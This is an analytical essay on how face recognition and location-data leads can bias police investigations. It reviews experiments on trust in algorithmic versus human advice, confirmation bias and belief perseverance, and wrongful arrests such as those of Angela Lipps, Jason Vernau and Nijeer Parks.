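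- Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked 605 Dutch adults to play members of a school board and decide which of three teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score, which came from an algorithm or from consultants.
- Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then heard what an AI or a human analyst recommended and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and all with some university education, who had done the same task.

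| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Computer as source | Human as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Extra false matches with "same person" instead of "different people" | 8.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Pearson and colleagues | Judgements that agreed with the guidance | 60.5% | 58.6% |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | People who followed a score that the written evaluation contradicted | 11.5% | 11.9% |
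| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Answers changed after advice | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Answers changed after advice | 12.1% | 11.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but some of the experiments could have missed a larger difference than others. Howard and colleagues' test results imply a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the difference between computer and human, so they might have missed an effect even if a computer's label swayed people twice as much as a human's. By the same kind of calculation, any advantage for AI was probably below about four points in Pearson and colleagues' task and five in the Dutch one. AI is therefore unlikely to have had much more authority than a person in those two tasks. A small advantage is still possible, and the difference slightly favours the computer in four of the five rows.

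People's stated trust is a poor guide to what they do. Howard and colleagues asked some volunteers beforehand whether they trusted a human to identify a person, and asked others the same about a computer. Eighteen per cent of the first group said no, compared with 8 per cent of the second, but the labels then swayed both groups about equally.

One result points towards a special role for AI. Among people who received AI guidance in Pearson and colleagues' experiment, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among people who received human guidance, trust in other humans was not significantly related to performance. The researchers conclude that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to create bias. But the two attitudes were measured with different questionnaires, and a pattern that is significant in only one group does not show that the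 groups differ unless the difference itself is tested.

These experiments also leave out part of what a detective experiences. The researchers made the human source as much like the machine as they could. In the Dutch study, the consultants gave the same score from 1 to 10 as the algorithm, and participants read that it was 95 per cent accurate in either case. That is the right way to test whether people respond to the word "algorithm" itself. But it gives the human an exact score and a reputation for accuracy, which are two of the main reasons to expect a machine to carry more weight. A detective's alternative to a face match is usually an anonymous caller or a hesitant witness, and neither comes with a score or a published error rate. She might therefore trust the match far more than the tip even if she doesn't care that it came from a machine.

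Some evidence suggests that a source's reputation matters. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the source of the advice had been extensively tested and trained for the task or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the source had been tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent of the time), and it made little difference whether the source was human. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often whether testing was finished or still under way (11.7 against 11.4 per cent). The cadets' response is sensible if the testing resembles the task. But a detective who has read that her software came first in a benchmark might respond the same way even if the benchmark used mugshots and she has a blurred still.

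### What people with training do

Most of these participants were members of the public with no training for the task. The cadets, whose job involves such decisions, were better at resisting wrong recommendations. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer by eye, they followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, including those where it was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

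The researchers think that military training, including training with AI, may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but the comparison can't settle this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers also adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

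Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they count this as algorithm aversion. The true level of distrust is probably lower. The public made 7,020 identifications, half of them in the easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the task included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice. The researchers count 1,592, so they seem to have included trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, where keeping that answer is no sign of aversion.

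The closest study of police is *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). In it, 124 Dutch street officers each worked through up to three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted where the offenders would flee and recommended one of two places to intercept them. Interviews with officers had shown which place experience would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, officers expect the offenders to flee in a fast car by motorway. The system recommended the expected place to some officers and the other place to the rest.

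Officers trusted the AI's advice more when it agreed with their own judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was about 5.3 when it agreed and 4.9 when it did not. Explanations of the recommendation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that police follow AI when it confirms what they already think, rather than trusting it blindly.

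The evidence for that conclusion is a little indirect, since it links agreement to trust, and trust to following the advice. The difference in trust is also small, and officers rated even advice that went against their judgement above the middle of the trust scale. There was no human adviser for comparison, so the officers might have been just as wary of a colleague who contradicted them.

The Dutch officers had their own opinions about where robbers go, but a detective who has only a still of a stranger has no opinion about who he is, so a face match has nothing to contradict. When she looks at the candidate's photograph, she will probably see a resemblance, because the software selected him for it, and her own judgement will seem to confirm the match. Selten and colleagues' officers trusted the system most under these conditions, so the results are less reassuring about face recognition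 than they first appear.

The match may also fit an investigator's prejudice. In a second experiment with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Participants were more likely to follow the low score when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, and again, whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. If the same holds for police work, officers will be least likely to question a wrong match when the suspect belongs to a group they already associate with crime.

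The stereotype effect did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities were found to have relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a predictor, with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. If so, a public failure can provide some of the feedback that everyday work does not. But the participants in the earlier experiments were ordinary citizens, so the change may have come from the different sample.

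### Whether the source changes what people do with an alibi

A direct test would give all investigators the same case but tell some that an algorithm named the suspect and others that a person did. It would then ask them, before and after they learned of an alibi, how likely the suspect was to be guilty. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest study to this question is the first experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, which set a score against other evidence. Participants chose which of three teachers should lose her job. The teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and each had a positive, mixed or negative written evaluation. The teacher with the lowest score always had the mixed or positive evaluation, so participants could not follow both the score and the evaluation. Most followed the evaluation. They chose the teacher with the negative evaluation 77 per cent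 of the time when the scores came from an algorithm and 81 per cent of the time when they came from consultants. In both groups, they chose the teacher with the lowest score about 12 per cent of the time, even though they had read that the score was 95 per cent accurate.

This result counts against the claim that a machine's verdict generally makes people ignore contrary evidence. But participants saw the score and the evaluation side by side, before they had made up their minds. A detective may have had the match for a week before the time sheet arrives, and by then she may have interviewed the man and told her supervisor about him. The evaluation was also a description of the teacher by someone from the school's own organisation, which people may find a better guide to teaching than a number. They might be quicker to dismiss a line in a time-clock record.

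The source of a lead could matter at this later stage. If an alibi contradicts a witness, the detective can go back and ask how sure the witness is, and the witness may waver. If it contradicts the software, she can rerun the search, but the same picture and database will normally return the same man. Getting the same result could feel like confirmation, even though it adds no evidence.

It is also possible that the source hardly matters by then. Once the detective has compared the photographs and found them alike, she may regard the identification as her own. Kahn and colleagues' participants seldom gave up their own answers, whether the contrary advice came from an AI or a human. A detective who saw the identification as her own would defend a suspect from a tip as stubbornly as one from a search.

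## How a named suspect narrows the search for evidence

A detective with no suspect has to ask who committed the crime, and almost anything she learns about the scene, the victim or the stolen goods could help her answer. Once she has a name, she usually asks whether that person did it. That question is reasonable, but in pursuing it she may stop looking for other suspects or skip checks that could clear this one. Either omission leaves the file one-sided, so she can reach the wrong conclusion even if she weighs everything in it fairly.

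Rossmo divides an investigation into three phases: obtaining evidence, processing suspects and convicting the offender. Processing suspects means coming up with names, deciding whom to look at first, and assessing them. A face recognition search does the first two of these steps at once, since it returns a ranked list of names. An officer who treats the top name as the answer skips the assessment.

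Checks that could clear a suspect are often also the best way to strengthen the case against a guilty one. In the earlier robbery example, the top name had a 40 per cent chance of being right. Suppose the robber wore a dark hooded top, and the detective could look for one in the suspect's wardrobe. If 90 per cent of guilty suspects and 60 per cent of innocent ones would own such a top (again, invented numbers), finding it raises the probability of guilt to only 50 per cent, and not finding it lowers the probability to 14 per cent. Asking the suspect's employer for the time-clock record would, as before, leave the probability at either just under 3 per cent or 57 per cent, so she would learn more from the record than from the search, whatever the result.

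### What people choose to investigate

The legal scholar Barbara O'Brien used mock murder files to study what people do once they have a suspect. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about a working paper she wrote with Phoebe Ellsworth, describes an experiment in which participants named the likely murderer halfway through the file. Nearly everyone chose the obvious suspect, and they still tended to suspect him after a stronger suspect appeared in the second half. In later research, students who named a suspect early also remembered facts, interpreted ambiguous evidence and chose lines of inquiry in ways that favoured that person's guilt. Asking people why their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias.

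*A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) gives figures for which inquiries participants chose in two related experiments. The file contained interviews with 22 witnesses, ballistics reports and photographic lineups. The early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had sacked some months before. Briggs had no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly placed him three blocks from the house 15 minutes before the shooting. Police later found an unregistered gun of the right calibre in his flat. But they learned that the shooting had probably happened an hour later than they first thought, and that a man who didn't look like Briggs had tried to pawn goods like those missing from the house. They also learned that the victim's nephew gambled and stood to inherit half of a large fortune.

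Participants then saw a list of 25 things the police might do next and circled the three that seemed most promising. Eight of the 25 concerned Briggs, so someone choosing at random would pick 0.96 of them on average. In the first experiment, with 123 students, those who had no special instructions picked an average of 1.05 Briggs items. Those who expected to record an argument that later participants would rate for persuasiveness picked 1.54. The averages in the second experiment were similar, at about 1.0 and 1.63.

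In both experiments, the people without special instructions were hardly drawn to Briggs. Those in the first had named a suspect halfway through and those in the second had not, yet both groups chose about the same number of inquiries into him. This seems to conflict with the finding that naming a suspect early causes bias, but a comparison between groups of about 20 people in separate experiments could easily miss a moderate effect. The effect of having to persuade someone is clearer because it appeared in both experiments. O'Brien was thinking of prosecutors, but a detective who applies for an arrest warrant also has to convince someone that she has the right man.

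An inquiry into Briggs might also have cleared him, so these figures are a better measure of whether people neglect other suspects than of whether they avoid evidence of innocence. *Let's find the evidence* (Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers, 2010) tested the second question. In three studies, participants read a case file and chose further police work from options likely either to incriminate the suspect or to exonerate him. In the first study, their choices followed their initial view of his guilt. People also chose more incriminating work when the crime was more serious and when the evidence in the file was stronger. In the third study, choosing incriminating work was correlated with convicting the suspect, although a strong belief in his guilt could have caused both.

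The participants did not favour incriminating work overall, and its share hardly rose above 50 per cent in any of the three studies. People apparently have no fixed preference for evidence of guilt, but lean further towards it the more convinced they already are that the suspect is guilty. If so, a detective who overrates a face match will also look less hard for an alibi, and would give too little weight to one if she found it. The effect of seriousness suggests that the bias should be weaker in shoplifting cases than in murders, which counts a little against Martin's suspicion that minor cases are more open to it.

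A named suspect may narrow real investigations more than these results imply, because the participants chose their next steps from a list that included checking an alibi and looking into the nephew. A detective has to think of such steps herself, and each one takes time she could spend on another case.

A suspect named by software probably narrows a detective's search about as much as one she identified herself. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003), researchers led 52 interrogators to believe either that most suspects were guilty or that most were innocent. Each then questioned one person, who was guilty or innocent of a mock theft. Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it. They had seen no evidence against the person they questioned, so an expectation from outside was enough to change what they asked.

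### When stopping at one suspect makes sense

Brent Snook and Richard Cullen argue that critics have been too quick to condemn tunnel vision. A detective who stops looking for more suspects once she has a viable one is using a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the information available. Such a rule may work well enough in practice. Psychologists have often concluded that heuristics lead to error, but they did so by comparing them with ideal statistical models that take everything into account, which no detective has the time or information to do. Snook and Cullen also point out that inquiries and scholars wanted to eradicate tunnel vision before anyone had studied it empirically in criminal investigations.

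In *Identifying Hypothesis Confirmation Behaviors in a Simulated Murder Investigation*, Wastell, Weeks and colleagues (2012) had people investigate a murder on a computer. In their second study, participants who failed to solve it tended to settle early on a suspect and then gather information that supported their choice. Those who succeeded considered several suspects for longer and looked at a wider range of information. This suggests that settling early makes a case harder to solve, but weaker investigators may just be more likely both to settle early and to get the answer wrong. In the first study, seeking confirmation did not distinguish participants who solved the case from those who didn't, although the unsuccessful ones stored more confirming than non-confirming information.

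Another problem with using such experiments against Snook and Cullen is that researchers who want to study bias need a case in which the obvious suspect is doubtful, and O'Brien wrote hers that way. If the obvious suspect is guilty in most real cases, a rule that fails in these experiments could still work well for police. O'Brien herself says that prosecutors are hardly irrational to see the evidence in a one-sided way if most of the people they charge are guilty.

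How well the rule works depends on how often the first lead is right. Suppose that 95 of 100 suspects are guilty when each was recognised by a witness who already knew the offender, and that 40 of 100 are guilty when each was ranked first by a face search, as in the robbery example. As before, time-clock records would correctly place half of the innocent suspects at work and falsely place 2 per cent of the guilty ones there.

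| Out of 100 suspects | Witness knew the offender | Face search |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 5 | 60 |
| Innocent, with a time-clock record | 2.5 | 30 |
| Guilty, with a false time-clock record | 1.9 | 0.8 |

With the witnesses, a detective would have to check 40 suspects to find one innocent person with a record, and nearly half of the records she found would be false, so she could reasonably skip the checks to save time. With the face search, about one check in three would help an innocent person, and almost all of the records would be genuine. If she skipped the checks out of habit with this weaker lead, she would put dozens of innocent people at risk of arrest.

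Police usually call someone a viable suspect because they know something about him, such as a motive or a reason to be nearby, but a face search may offer only a resemblance. If resemblance is enough to make a suspect viable, everyone on the candidate list qualifies, and a detective who stops at the first viable suspect will stop looking for others as soon as the search finishes.

Snook and Cullen's argument is about looking for more suspects, and it is not a reason to skip checking the one a detective already has. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police could have discovered that they had the wrong person without finding another suspect.

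### Arrests without independent evidence

The best evidence of how often American police skip such checks comes from journalists. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) drew on contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 police departments that used face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules.

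In several cases, officers did nothing to link the suspect to the crime beyond comparing the photographs themselves or showing the suspect's picture to a witness. Some officers wrote reports that treated the match as settled, and an officer who believes that has no reason to look for an alibi. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

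Fifteen out of 23 is nearly two-thirds, but the true share among all 75 departments could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of the other 52 had made such an arrest, to 89 per cent, if all of them had. The review also counts a department once whether it made one arrest of this kind or fifty, so it doesn't show how often officers skip corroboration.

A lack of independent evidence also doesn't mean that the person was innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people this way. One pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the review appeared. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, told The Washington Post that officers should be free to use their common sense to identify suspects. But Edakoth and colleagues' experiment with volunteers showed that common sense offers little protection against a lookalike.

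### A face on a false identity card

On 14 July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, over 1,000 miles away. Sottile describes the case for CNN in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*. After a series of bank frauds in and around Fargo, police in neighbouring West Fargo used Clearview AI to search for the face on a fake identity card from one of the frauds. The software returned a potential suspect with features similar to Lipps's, and West Fargo police sent the report to Fargo police.

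The match was for a photograph on a card, which might not show the person who stood at the bank counter. According to Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs. They also didn't send those photographs to the state's trained face recognition analysts. West Fargo police had the same report, decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, and took no further action. The departments were investigating different frauds, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that police don't have to make an arrest after a match.

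Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers flew her to North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her lawyer there obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors told the Fargo detective about the records on 12 December. The charges were dropped on 23 December, and Lipps left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest. According to her lawyers, officers knew she lived in Tennessee, but the lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota.

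The police say their case did not rest on the software alone. Zibolski told CNN that investigators had also taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI", and MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* reports the same position. Sottile could not establish what other evidence tied Lipps to the frauds. An officer's own comparison of the pictures would not have been independent of the match, and any better evidence would have to be strong to outweigh bank records from another state.

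The length of her detention may also have other causes. Fargo police said they couldn't determine whether she had stayed in the Tennessee jail because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Her lawyers say they have seen an email notifying North Dakota officials of the arrest on the day it happened. Zibolski acknowledged "a couple of errors" and barred his officers from using West Fargo's system, but he did not apologise, because police still didn't know who was involved in the frauds. Prosecutors can refile the charges, which the court had dismissed. Lipps's lawyers said they were exploring civil rights claims.

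Bank records are one check that detectives can easily overlook once they are asking whether a particular person did it. The records have nothing to do with the fake card, the surveillance pictures or the stolen money, so a detective would think of them only if asking where Lipps would have been if she were innocent.

### The right face and the wrong customer

Jason Vernau's case shows that police can arrest the wrong person even when the software is right. In July 2024, Miami police accused Vernau, a medical entrepreneur, of cashing a fraudulent cheque for $36,000 at a branch of Truist bank. Face recognition had correctly identified him as the man in a surveillance image. But Vernau had been at the bank that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. According to a prosecutor's summary seen by The Washington Post, an investigator at the bank had sent police the wrong clip.

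Vernau spent three days in jail. His lawyer says police never looked at his bank accounts or at the time stamp of the transaction. Vernau asked the detectives where his fingerprints and signature on the cheque were. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the Miami police opened an internal investigation into how officers handled it.

The case against Vernau depended on both the claim that he was the man in the picture and the claim that the man in the picture was the fraudster. The software could help only with the first. Suppose a match is 99 per cent certain, and that one time in ten the bank sends a clip of the wrong customer. The probability that the matched person is the fraudster is then 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 per cent, and a perfect program would raise it only to 90. Checking the time stamp would help far more, but an officer who knows that face recognition can be wrong may put all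 her effort into comparing the faces. In this case, a closer comparison would have made her more certain about Vernau, who was the man in the picture but not the fraudster.

This is also a reason to doubt that better software will solve the problem. Fewer false matches would mean fewer arrests like that of Lipps, but would not help someone in Vernau's position and might make police less inclined to check.

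### A phone and a borrowed car

Location data can mislead police in a similar way. In March 2018, someone in a white Honda Civic shot a man dead in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. After other leads failed, police obtained a warrant that required Google to identify devices that had been near the killing. The data pointed to Jorge Molina, a warehouse worker, and police arrested him in December. As The New York Times reported in 2019, Molina also owned a white Civic, although the security video did not show the number plate or the gunman.

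Molina spent nearly a week in jail before the case against him failed. Police later arrested his mother's former boyfriend, who had sometimes used the car.

Unlike the officers who arrested Vernau, these detectives had a second piece of evidence, a video, that didn't come from the location data. But neither the phone data nor the video identified a person. The data could show only where a device linked to Molina's account had been, and the video showed only a common model of car. Someone who borrowed his car while carrying a device signed in to his account would have produced both. So it mattered who else drove the Civic, and detectives are more likely to ask that when they are still wondering who the killer was than when they are trying to prove that it was the owner.

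### The count of known wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 publicly known cases of American police wrongly arresting someone because of an incorrect face recognition result. The earliest is the arrest of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in February 2019, and the latest is the arrest of Beau Burgess in Florida in August 2025. Vernau is not on the list, presumably because his match was correct, and adding him makes 15. Molina doesn't belong on it because his arrest involved no face recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over a dozen.

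Kimberlee Williams, the newest person on the ACLU's list, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Over the winter of 2019–20, someone withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at Maryland banks. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list, and a member ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants. They didn't check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma. They also didn't look for other suspects or follow up a fraudulent cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts. Williams spent six months in jail.

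Many of the other checks would have been even simpler. Michael Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Yu and Wessler name four people, including Lipps and Kimberlee Williams, who lived far from the crime and whose whereabouts police appear not to have investigated.

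But these cases are probably not typical. A person with a visible difference or an alibi in another state has a good chance of proving the mistake. Someone of the right build who lives nearby and was alone that evening may never be able to. Delay makes it harder still. Police in St. Louis first approached Christopher Gatlin eight months after the crime, when he could no longer show where he had been. The known cases show that police sometimes skip easy checks, but we can't use them to estimate how many wrongful arrests those checks would prevent.

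Any published total also lags behind the actual arrests, because some become widely known only years later. In January 2025, The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests, including Vernau's. The ACLU's list includes four more that had already happened by then, which raises the known number up to that date to twelve. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, but her case became widely known only in 2026. Sources also disagree on the details of known cases. The ACLU lists a Florida man as Robert Dillion and dates his arrest to August 2024, while CBS News calls him Richard Dillon and says that police arrested him in 2023.

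More errors stay hidden because suspects often don't learn that software was involved. The Washington Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose its use. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". All eight cases in the newspaper's count ended in dismissal, which is usually how such a mistake comes to light. Any such count would miss an innocent person who pleaded guilty to a minor theft in exchange for a short sentence.

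The count of fifteen wrongful arrests can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police have made. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its software, but most departments have no duty to report their use of face recognition, and few keep records of it. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be much more alarming out of a few hundred arrests from matches than out of a hundred thousand.

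For the same reason, the count doesn't show whether a lead from software is more dangerous than one from a person. A registry of American exonerations lists 986 since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, according to The Washington Post, far more than 15. But police have relied on witnesses in many more cases, and the registry covers people whom courts convicted, while everyone in the newspaper's count of wrongful arrests went free when the charges collapsed. A fair comparison would need a list of people police arrested on a bad tip and later released, and no such list seems to exist.

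## How evidence of innocence is explained away

The detectives who sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest never checked whether she had been in Maryland. Other police officers have had evidence of innocence in front of them, such as a suspect's tattooed arms, and pursued the suspect anyway. They may have overlooked the evidence, or noticed it and found a reason to discount it. In the 1970s, psychologists began to study an extreme version of the second possibility, in which people keep a belief even after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

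### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with a total of 60 high school girls and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, believing this tested their social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. In a later debriefing, they explained that they had assigned these results at random. The participants accepted this, but those first told they had done well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly.

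In the second experiment by Ross and colleagues, observers watched the participants receive the false results and then overheard the debriefing. They also kept much of their first impression. The observers' position was closer to a detective's, because they were judging somebody else and had no pride at stake. A longer debriefing, which also described how false impressions persist, generally removed the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

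People may keep a belief after the evidence for it is discredited because they have thought of other reasons for it. A student told she is good at spotting fake notes might recall that friends often confide in her, which remains true after she learns that her score was invented. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this idea with beliefs about firefighters.

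In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers to five questions that offered a risky and a cautious choice. The successful man preferred risks in the version half of the students read and avoided them in the other version. Each student wrote a page explaining how risk-taking and success were related. The researchers then told 40 of the students that information in the cases had been invented to suggest that relationship, and asked all 60 what they personally believed about it.

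In one question, students estimated how much more often successful firefighters would take the risky option than unsuccessful ones. Students who still trusted the cases answered 52 percentage points on average if they had read that risk-takers succeed, and minus 14 if they had read the opposite. After the debriefing, the averages were 36 and minus 1. The gap between the groups shrank from 66 points to 37, so more than half of it remained even though nothing was left to support it. Anderson and colleagues describe the effect of the debriefing as minimal, which is a little too strong for a drop of that size, but the groups were so small that the overall weakening of belief could be due to chance.

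The second experiment, with another 60 students, varied whether they wrote an explanation before learning that the cases were fictitious. The table shows the gap between the two groups' beliefs after debriefing, as a share of the gap among students who wrote no explanation and were not debriefed.

| What students predicted | Gap left if they had written an explanation | Gap left if they had not |
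|---|---|---|
| How often good and bad firefighters take risks | 67% | 48% |
| The same for five new questions | 84% | 45% |
| Which new trainees would succeed | 73% | 15% |

Writing an explanation made students hold on to the false belief more strongly on every measure, although the difference on the first measure alone could be due to chance. Without an explanation, the belief had little effect on their predictions about new trainees. Each group had only ten students, so the percentages are rough.

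Anderson and colleagues accept that someone can have good reason to keep a belief after losing the original evidence for it. For example, the cases might have reminded students of something true about firefighting. But students who had read opposite cases ended up with opposite beliefs, so they couldn't all be right. One who had read that risk-takers succeed told the researchers that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

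A detective who looks into the life of a man the software has matched will often find something that seems to explain why he would commit the crime, such as debts or an old conviction for theft. If an analyst then withdraws the match, the debts and the conviction may still seem to explain why he did it, even though plenty of innocent men have both.

Examiners can find reasons for a match in the faces themselves. The Washington Post reports that Jennifer Coulson, the trained image examiner in Michigan who wrongly picked out Robert Williams, said in a 2023 deposition that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and also praised the thickness of his lips and cheeks. Those likenesses would still be visible in the photographs even if the software's ranking turned out to be worthless. But she was speaking about three years after the arrest and may have found some of her reasons later.

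Later studies suggest that a good correction can remove most of a false belief. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reports that most early research found ordinary debriefing inadequate and that more detailed versions tend to work better. In the paper's first study, 373 students watched a video of a theft. Some then answered questions containing false details, such as a stolen camera when the thief had taken a wallet. A week later, some of those who had been debriefed still remembered the false details. In the second study, with 439 people, the false details had no lasting effect if the debriefing named them.

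*Unringing the bell* reports that a debriefing also removed most false beliefs about an event that never happened. The share of participants who believed in the event fell from 52 per cent before the debriefing to 7 per cent immediately afterwards, and was 8 per cent among those who replied three days later. In an experiment with 251 participants, Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, found that writing an explanation for the opposite claim moderately reduced participants' belief perseverance.

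False beliefs therefore seem easier to correct than they did in 1980. But experimenters can correct them more easily than a defence lawyer can, because they invented the false information. They can say exactly what was false, and participants have little reason to doubt them. An alibi contradicts a match without identifying the error behind it, and a detective can choose to doubt the alibi instead.

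### Doubting the witness who disagrees

The Swedish psychologist Karl Ask and his colleague Pär Anders Granhag studied how working investigators make this choice. In one experiment from Ask's doctoral thesis (2006), 49 investigators considered a homicide case and a witness who either supported or contradicted the main theory. The witness had the same background and saw the events under the same conditions in both versions, but investigators judged the statement less reliable when it contradicted the theory. Those with a strong need for closure, a preference for a firm answer over uncertainty, were less likely to change their view of the case in response to the witness.

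Another experiment in the thesis did not turn out as predicted. Fifty investigators and 68 students were given one of two hypotheses about a homicide and then read the same evidence. The students interpreted the evidence to fit the hypothesis they were given, but the investigators interpreted it as incriminating in both conditions. The investigators may have been unaffected by the hypothesis only because they leaned towards guilt from the start, so this null result is not reassuring. If detectives generally lean towards guilt, it may matter little whether a suspect's name came from software or a caller.

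An investigator's mood can also affect how they judge evidence. In Ask's study of 61 investigators, whether a witness's statement fitted the main theory influenced sad investigators but not angry ones. The angry investigators judged the statement only by what they thought of the witness and ignored the conditions in which the witness had seen the events, so they weren't necessarily more careful.

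A detective can reasonably be somewhat more doubtful of a witness who contradicts her than of one who agrees with her. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of her suspect, and a witness of a kind who is right 80 per cent of the time says that someone else committed the crime. The witness then has a 69 per cent chance of being wrong, so the detective has reason to doubt the statement, but her confidence in the suspect should also fall from 90 per cent to 69. She would be wrong to dismiss the statement as probably mistaken and stay at 90. If she had started at 40 per cent, the chance that the top name was right in the robbery example, the witness would have only a 14 per cent chance of being wrong.

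*The 'elasticity' of criminal evidence* (Ask, Rebelius and Granhag, 2008) reports signs that people doubt contradicting evidence more than this reasoning justifies. Police trainees read about a homicide and then received one piece of evidence, from a witness, a photograph or a DNA test, that either supported or contradicted their suspicion. They rated contradicting evidence as less reliable and thought of more arguments against it, which the researchers call asymmetrical scepticism. They also lowered their opinion of that type of evidence in general, although one witness in one case, for example, is almost no basis for judging witnesses in general.

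The scepticism was stronger for witness evidence than for DNA or photographs. The researchers explain this by elasticity, the extent to which people can justify reading a piece of evidence in different ways. A detective can always suggest that a witness was too far away or is lying for a friend, but she has fewer grounds for dismissing a DNA result. Part of the difference may be reasonable, because a more reliable test should be harder to overrule.

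*Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence* (Ask, Reinhard and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up study, tried to explain elasticity by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their ideas conflict. In two experiments, law students judged a homicide suspect's guilt and then received DNA or witness evidence. A witness who contradicted their judgment made them uncomfortable, but contradictory DNA evidence did not, possibly because it left them little choice but to change their minds. Some of the researchers' other predictions had little support, so elasticity is better established than the reason for it.

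Many alibis are elastic. Alonzo Sawyer, whom Maryland transit police arrested in March 2022 for an assault on a bus driver, said he was at his sister-in-law's house at the time. Officers could easily assume that a relative would lie for him. A time-clock record or a bank statement is harder to explain away, though the 2008 experiment did not test such records.

Judges may fail to correct a detective's leanings. Rassin (2020), in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, gave each of 105 Dutch criminal judges one of two versions of a case file. The versions differed in details that proved nothing about guilt, such as the seriousness of the crime and the suspect's facial appearance. These details affected how convinced the judges were of the suspect's guilt and how strongly they then preferred further inquiries that might confirm it. Because more than one detail differed,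 it is unclear which mattered. The judges' preferences for further inquiries are also only indirect evidence of how they would treat an alibi already in the file.

### What police knew about Nijeer Parks

In February 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks as a robbery suspect after a face recognition search. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man. If detectives knew this at the time, they dismissed a kind of evidence that police trainees in the 2008 experiment found relatively hard to doubt.

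Published accounts leave it unclear whether police knew that this evidence pointed to someone else when they arrested Parks. The Washington Post, using documents from Parks's later lawsuit, reports that police arrested him even though the evidence "clearly pointed" to another person. Yu and Wessler write that police did not wait for the results of the analysis. Both accounts can be true, because evidence may point to another man before anyone has analysed it.

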